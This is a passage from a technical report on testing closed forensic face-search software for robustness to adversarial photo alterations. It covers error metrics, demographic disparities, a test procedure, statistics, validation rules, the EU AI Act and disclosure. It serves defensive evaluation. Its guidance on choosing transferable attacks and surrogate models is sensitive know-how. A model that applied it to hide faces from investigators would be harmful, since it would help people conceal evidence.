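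Papers also define average distance in different ways. Kuppa and colleagues define both a root-mean-square change and an average ℓ2 distance. The ℓ2 distance isn't divided by the number of colour values, so it grows with the size of the image and can only be compared between images of the same size. Changing every colour value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1,550 in a crop of 112 × 112 pixels and about 13,900 in a photo of 1,000 × 1,000.

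The tester should measure structural similarity on the face alone. If the face filled a fifth of the picture and the rest was unchanged, Adv-TGD's score of 0.981 for the whole picture would mean only about 0.90 for the face.

Human tests need to measure separately whether viewers can tell that a photo has been altered and whether they still recognise the person. The first matters if an examiner might notice the alteration and look more closely. The second determines whether the image is adversarial or just a disguise. Faint noise might be noticeable without affecting recognition, while a change to the shape of the jaw could look natural but make the person unrecognisable. Shapira and colleagues asked only about identity.

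Viewers should also see the altered photo without its clean copy beside it in tests of whether they notice the change. Examiners rarely have both versions, and differences are much easier to spot side by side.

### Differences between demographic groups

Error rates can differ greatly between groups of people at the same threshold. Grother gives false match rates by country of birth for one algorithm comparing men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about one in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland, and about one in 1,550, or 15 times as high, when both were born in Ghana.

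On a phone with 20,000 faces of other people, the first rate would produce about one false match per search and the second about 13. This extreme case assumes that all those faces belong to young men from the same country as the suspect. But people's photos often show relatives and friends of similar background, so an average over random pairs from around the world would probably understate the number of false matches.

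These differences persist in newer algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) covers results from September 2026, in which ten algorithms were within 0.01 percentage points of each other on mugshots. When algorithms are this close, buyers may learn more from the differences between groups than from the ranking.

To measure how error rates differ between groups, a tester should use one threshold for everyone, as a lab would. In a 2019 study, NIST set the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate for white men and applied it to other groups. A separate threshold for each group would hide the disparity, unless the product also used separate thresholds in practice.

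The tester should report false matches, missed matches and attack success for each group, because an attack may not affect all groups equally. Scamardo's master's thesis, *AI Forensics* (2026), found that differences between demographic groups in a face model's embeddings correlated with differences in how easily attacks changed those embeddings. A correlation in one experiment doesn't establish the cause or show that commercial products behave the same way. But a causal link is plausible for impersonation, because if the embeddings of strangers in one group are already close together, an attacker needs to change an embedding less to make one person match another.

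Dividing the 200 people in the test plan evenly among eight groups would leave only 25 in each. That would be enough to reveal a difference as large as the one between Poland and Ghana only if the gallery provides many thousands of comparisons for each group. For missed matches, each person contributes only ten gallery photos, so a few unusually difficult faces could account for an apparent gap between groups.

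## Running a fair test of a closed product

A tester who can't see inside a product can still control which photos go in and record which ones come back. With that, the tester can measure how many altered photos the software misses. A low number is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the product is robust or that the attack was badly made.

### The procedure

The steps below use the image collections from the test plan above and assume the attacker has no copy of the product. The tester practices the steps on the development photos, then runs them once on the final photos.

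1. Write down the question. No test can answer "Is the product robust?", but one can answer "Of the photos this version finds when they are clean, what share does it miss after an alteration of up to 8 colour levels?" The tester should also name the main result in advance. Four attacks, two probes and three thresholds give 24 success rates, and the most striking one may owe a lot to chance.
2. Fix the product version and settings. The record should include the version of the face module, if the software shows it, the processing options, the similarity threshold or the number of results an examiner would read, and the computer and graphics card. Automatic updates should be off.
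3. Run the clean collection and record the results. If half of the clean photos are missing, the cause may be an unticked option or a file format the software can't read, and the tester should fix it before testing any attack.
4. Load the clean, noise and altered collections as separate cases. All three need the same neutral file names, dates and folder structure, so that only the pixels differ. A hash of every file, taken before loading, shows later which version went into which case.
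5. Repeat each run, at least once with the files in a different order. A search should return the same results, but some grouping methods depend on the order in which they process faces. Repeats measure consistency and don't enlarge the sample: three runs of 600 photos are still 600 photos.
6. Score the results with a script that compares the exported file names with the answer key. Anyone who has to judge an unclear case should not know which collection it came from.
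7. Report the question, the version, the settings, the raw counts and any departure from the plan.

The raw counts matter more than the percentages because a reader can recalculate every measure in the previous section from the number of photos matched in both versions, in only one, and in neither.

### Controls for ordinary damage

The noise copies show how many misses come from any disturbance to the photo. For a fair comparison, the noise has to match the attack in overall size as well as in its largest change. A one-step gradient attack moves nearly every colour value by the full 8 levels, while noise drawn evenly from −8 to 8 has a root-mean-square change of only about 4.9. Randomly adding or subtracting exactly 8 to or from each colour value gives a closer match.

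Smooth attacks survive shrinking better than random noise does, so a better control for them is a pattern made for one person's photo and laid over someone else's face. The pattern has the same size and smoothness but was not designed for that face. For attacks that edit a face through an image generator, the tester can pass the photo through the same generator as a control, without trying to move the embedding.

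Testing recompression requires two more collections. Recompressed clean photos show how many photos the product misses because of compression alone, and recompressed altered photos show whether the alteration still works. Testing two quality levels is better than testing one, because a milder setting can sometimes undo an alteration that survives a harsher one.

### Proof that the attack works

These controls keep testers from blaming the attack for the classifier's ordinary errors. Testers need two further checks to avoid judging the product robust when the attack was merely weak.

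The tester should first run the saved, altered photos through the surrogate models used to make them. Using the saved files matters because researchers sometimes test images with fractional colour values that ordinary photo files can't store. If the attack fails on the surrogates, something went wrong in making or saving the images.

The second check, like the experiment by Ahmadieh and Karimian, tests the images on open face models that were not used to make them. Each held-out model should detect, align and crop the face from the whole photo, as a product would, and its match threshold should be set to give the same false match rate.

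| Success on held-out open models | Success on the product | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The product is vulnerable to this attack |
| High | Low | The product resists this attack, or its image preparation weakens it |
| Low | Low | The attack is weak, so the result is no evidence of robustness |
| Low | High | The product has an unusual weakness, or some files failed to load |

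The tester has to define "high" before seeing the product's results. One reasonable rule is to include an attack in the final test only if it hides at least half of the photos from each of two held-out models. Half is arbitrary, but without some rule it is too easy to call an attack strong when the product withstands it.

### Choosing the attacks

The best guide to which attacks transfer well is a study of ordinary objects rather than faces. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than 100 attacks under common conditions, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16 colour levels. They made most of the altered images on a single surrogate, ResNet-50, then tested the images on seven other ordinary models and five defences.

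The table shows four of the attacks. MEF searches for alterations that keep working when the image changes slightly, and OPS combines many random transformations and disturbances when computing the alteration. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches. The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, but the last column leaves it out.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Average without the surrogate |
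|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

All four attacks look equally good on the surrogate. On ViT, the plain iterative attack succeeded on fewer than one image in ten, while OPS succeeded on nine in ten with the same budget.

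Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than an older method called variance tuning, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. They recommend comparing each attack with others of its own type and reporting how much computation it needs.

These success rates, like those in RobFR, include images the model would have got wrong anyway. Against an adversarially trained model, even the plain iterative attack scored 39.7%, and most of the stronger attacks scored only a little more. The most likely explanation is that this model got more than a third of the images wrong without any attack.

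Attacks that aim for a specific wrong answer, as impersonation does, transferred much less well. One of them succeeded on every image with ResNet-50 but on only 0.9% with ViT. Testers therefore need to show that their impersonation images work, even if they have already shown that their dodging images do.

The ranking could be different for faces, because face search compares embeddings instead of choosing a label. A tester can use the benchmark to shortlist attacks, then compare them on open face models with the development photos. The final set should include a standard attack that allows comparison with older studies, the attack that transferred best in the tests on open models, and one that changes the face smoothly, since cropping and compression weaken fine noise most.

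### Choosing the surrogate models

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing surrogates by their similarity to the target. They suggest using at least three, preferably five or more, including at least one that closely resembles the target and one that doesn't. Two surrogates that resemble each other may share the same weaknesses, so the second would add little.

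They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester feeds the same images to two networks and, for each network, makes a table of how similar its internal responses are for every pair of images. If K and L are the two tables, then

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)],

where HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) measures how strongly the two tables vary together. The result lies between 0 and 1. Most pairs of convolutional networks, the older design that includes ResNet-50, score between 0.32 and 0.57, so Cox and Bunzel suggest treating models above about 0.55 as similar and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar.

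The proposal suits a vendor testing its own model before release. An outsider can't calculate CKA for a closed product because the software doesn't expose its internal responses. The paper contains no experiments, and its suggested cut-offs come from general image models.

It is also unclear how well similarity between networks predicts whether an attack will transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which examined many convolutional networks, reports that the success of some transferred attacks varied widely. More complex networks such as DenseNet were less similar to the others, so they should have been harder to attack if similarity were the main influence, but complex networks were more vulnerable.

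For a tester without access to the model, a sensible pool has face models with different architectures and training losses, including at least one transformer and FaceNet, which was the outlier in several of the experiments above. Five could serve as surrogates and two more as the held-out models. The vendor might also be willing to name the type of architecture. *FACESEC* found that knowing the architecture helps an attacker more than knowing the training data.

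If the product displays similarity scores, testers can also use the product and each open model to rank the same few hundred pairs of clean photos. The open model whose ranking best matches the product's may be the one most closely related to it. This shortcut is untested, and two models can agree on clean photos but fail on different altered ones.

Attacking several surrogates at once helps. In the object benchmark, the momentum attack succeeded against ViT on 14.5% of images when Wang, Ge and colleagues used ResNet-50 alone as the surrogate, and on 32.2% when they used four convolutional networks together. The four networks had a lot in common, which probably limited the gain.

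### What a finite set of attacks can establish

One altered photo that the product misses is enough to show a weakness, provided the product finds the photo's clean copy and noise copy, but failed attacks can't rule out a weakness, however many are tried. With a budget of 8 levels, each of the 37,632 colour values in a small face crop can take up to 17 values, which allows up to about 10^46,304 different images. Cox and Bunzel argue that complete coverage is infeasible because there are so many possible images and nobody can map which of them would fool a given model.

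They suggest estimating the remaining risk with a regression, a statistical model that would predict success rates for attacks nobody has run. The prediction could help a vendor compare two designs, but it shouldn't appear in a test report as a measured rate. It would depend on untried attacks behaving like the tried ones, and attackers look for attacks that behave differently.

A careful conclusion therefore names the attacks, the surrogates and the budget: "None of these four attacks, made on these five surrogates with a budget of 8 levels, hid more than 6% of the photos." The report should also give the share of photos hidden by at least one attack. If four attacks each hide a different 6%, an owner who can't test them against the product will hide 6%, but an owner with a trial copy could choose the right attack for each photo and hide 24%.

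### How certain the numbers are

Suppose the software misses 5 of 50 altered photos, all of which it found when they were clean. The observed rate is 10%, but the rate over many similar photos could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. This range is the 95% Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of photos and z is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 2% to 18%. It breaks down when the software misses nothing, because it then gives a range from 0% to 0%.

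With no misses in 300 photos, the upper limit on the miss rate is near 1%. The usual shortcut divides 3 by the number of photos, which gives a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 1.3%. To bring the one-sided limit below 5%, a tester needs 59 photos without a miss, and to bring it below 0.1%, about 3,000.

These calculations assume that every photo is independent, which isn't true of ten photos of one person. If the software has trouble with someone's face, it may miss several of that person's photos. In the worst case, 300 photos of 30 people give no more information than 30 independent photos, and the upper limit on the miss rate after no misses is nearly 10% instead of 1%.

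Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, tested six ways of calculating intervals for face matching. In one simulation, with 50 people and five images each, they gave two algorithms the same error rate, but three of the six methods could still lead a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse. Only a Wilson interval adjusted for the dependence between images stayed accurate throughout, and they recommend it when errors are rare.

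A rough version of the adjustment replaces the number of photos with a smaller effective number:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here m is the number of photos per person, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two photos of the same person. The final test in the plan has 60 people with ten photos each. Suppose the software finds all 600 clean copies and misses 60 of the altered ones. If ρ is 0.2, the 600 photos give about as much information as 214 independent ones, and the interval around the 10% miss rate widens from 8–13% to 7–15%. Adding people would narrow the interval more than adding photos of the same people.

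Another approach is to resample by person. A computer draws 60 people at random from the 60 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate using all the photos of each person drawn. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This is reasonable for missed matches unless they are very rare. If the software missed nothing, every draw would contain no misses, and the interval would again run from 0% to 0%.

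Resampling by person doesn't work for false matches, because each one involves two people. Researchers have often used this method, but Fogliato and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow at every error rate they tried. Their analysis covers comparisons of two images. In a search of a whole gallery, one stranger who resembles many people can affect the results for all of them, so intervals for ranked results are more approximate.

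### Comparing each photo with its own copy

The clean and altered collections contain the same photos, so the tester should compare them photo by photo. In the 100-photo example from the previous section, 32 photos matched only when clean and two matched only when altered. The other 66 gave the same result both times, so they provide no evidence of an effect in either direction.

McNemar's test uses only the 34 photos whose result changed. If the alteration had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 32 to 2 would then happen about once in 14 million attempts.

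The size of the effect is more useful than the significance test. The miss rate rose by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 40. Treating the clean and altered photos as two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, about 17 to 43, because it ignores that difficult photos are difficult in both versions.

These figures also assume that the photos are independent. Resampling by person, as before, corrects for this if the clean, noise and altered copies of each person's photos are kept together. Repeating the calculation with the noise copies in place of the clean ones shows how much of the rise comes from the attack's design rather than ordinary disturbance.

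### What validation rules ask for

Forensic labs already have to test their tools, but none of the main guidance covers altered images in identity sorting.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which publishes guidance for forensic labs, recommends testing search tools before first use and after every major update (*Minimum Requirements for Testing Tools Used in Digital and Multimedia Forensics*, version 2.1, March 2024). The lab either runs the tool on material with known contents or checks the results by hand. The known material may include corrupted data, but SWGDE doesn't mention adversarial images.

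It is unclear whether this guidance applies to face search. It defines search tools as those that identify files meeting a given criterion, such as a keyword, date or file type, and face search seems to fit. But it excludes "software used for interpretive purposes", and a lab could argue that judging whether two faces match is interpretation. Even if the guidance applies, a product could pass such a test by finding a few clear portraits. SWGDE states that the test establishes only a tool's core function, not its limits.

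SWGDE's documentation requirements are more helpful. They include the purpose, tester, date, procedure, test material with expected results, anomalies and known limitations, which covers most of what the procedure above produces. SWGDE also warns that comparing two tools can miss an error when both have the same underlying problem. This is a risk with altered photos because an attack that transfers may fool both products, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

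SWGDE's *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison* (version 1.2, June 2022) treats a face match as an investigative lead that trained staff must review and that can't justify an arrest by itself. It doesn't address missed matches.

NIST runs the Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme, which writes test specifications and publishes results for forensic tools. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) turns five parts of the programme into an automated benchmark with 63 test cases and 10,968 scenarios. The parts cover text search, recovery of deleted files, reconstruction of files from fragments, the Windows registry (a database of system settings) and SQLite databases. None involves recognising faces or the content of pictures.

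Testers of registry software already accept that a suspect may tamper with the input, and the same reasoning applies to photos. Fifteen of the registry tests use deliberately manipulated files, for example with hidden entries or false data sizes, and under NIST's requirements a tool should notify the user of abnormal information. One open-source program scored about 0.95 out of 1 on several of the registry tests but only 0.004 on one with a manipulated file, though the expected answers came from another open-source program, which could be the one at fault.

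Wickramasekara and colleagues designed the benchmark so that others can add new kinds of test, which could include face search. Its scoring would need to change, because it averages F-scores over all test cases and, as the previous section showed, a high F-score can hide a successful attack on one person's photos.

NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a page updated in August 2026, describes a newer project to evaluate software that detects deepfakes and other AI-generated media. The planned guidelines include checks for face swaps and evidence degraded by social media compression, as well as new tests after every software update. NIST also wants detectors to withstand filters meant to obstruct forensic analysis, which are close to adversarial attacks.

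However, the project is about whether a picture is genuine, not which photos on a phone show the same person. NIST also plans to summarise performance with the area under the curve, which has the weakness described in the previous section. But NIST wants examiners to learn to run their own evaluations, and its training kit will include sample data and scoring tools. A lab that can test a deepfake detector this way would have most of the skills it needs to test a face search.

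### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act could make robustness a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must address threats that include inputs designed to make a model err. The Act sets no maximum error rate.

Face search on a seized phone is probably high-risk, but this isn't settled. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing them with a reference database. The Act also covers systems that work on recorded material. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives face recognition that picks out selected people in media archives as an example of a high-risk use. Searching a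 phone for a suspect is technically similar and has more serious consequences for the person.

The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and a vendor could argue that its software qualifies because it only prepares material for an examiner. According to the law firm William Fry, these exemptions are narrow under the draft guidelines and never apply to a system that profiles people. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, notes that the Commission may assess several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision. Selling the face module separately from the rest of a forensic suite might therefore not avoid the duty.

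Automatic grouping is a harder case. Software that sorts unnamed faces into piles compares the photos with each other rather than with a database of known people, so a vendor has a better argument that the software doesn't identify anyone. That argument weakens once an examiner marks one face as the suspect and opens the rest of the pile.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that it will now apply to all Annex III systems, including biometrics and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force in July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*. The Act also gives systems already on the market more leeway, so an older version in a police lab may not have to comply on the new date. Until the duty applies, a lab that wants evidence of robustness has to ask for it in its purchase contract or run the test itself.

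### Licences and disclosure

The tester should read the product's licence before starting. Some licences forbid publishing test results without the vendor's permission, under terms called DeWitt clauses, after a researcher whose tests showed Oracle's database performing poorly in the 1980s. Many licences also ban reverse engineering. Loading photos through the normal interface is ordinary use, but extracting the face model to attack it directly probably isn't. A trial licence may allow only an assessment before purchase, and some vendors sell only to the police.

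A tester who finds a ban on publication needs legal advice, because whether a court would enforce it depends on the country and the wording. The safest solution is written permission that covers the test and publication. The vendor can reasonably ask to check the facts, but a right to block the report would make any favourable result hard to trust, since readers couldn't know whether the vendor had blocked unfavourable ones.

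If the test finds a serious weakness, there are good reasons to tell the vendor before publishing the results. Publishing working images would help people hide evidence, and because attacks transfer, it could help them against other products too. The vendor may also spot a mistake in the test, such as a wrong setting.

But secrecy also has drawbacks. Labs are using the product in current cases, and an examiner who knows that it misses altered photos can look for them in other ways. A defendant may also need to know that the software can link the wrong person. And a vendor can't always fix a face model as quickly as an ordinary bug, because a new model needs training and testing. Waiting for a complete repair could therefore delay disclosure indefinitely.

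A fixed deadline is a reasonable compromise. Security researchers often give a vendor about 90 days before they publish. Meanwhile, the tester could warn police labs privately, which fits SWGDE's suggestion that labs share test reports with significant findings. The public report would then name the product and version and give the error counts, the budget and the general type of attack. It would leave out the altered images and the exact attack settings, which the tester could share with other researchers to check the result.
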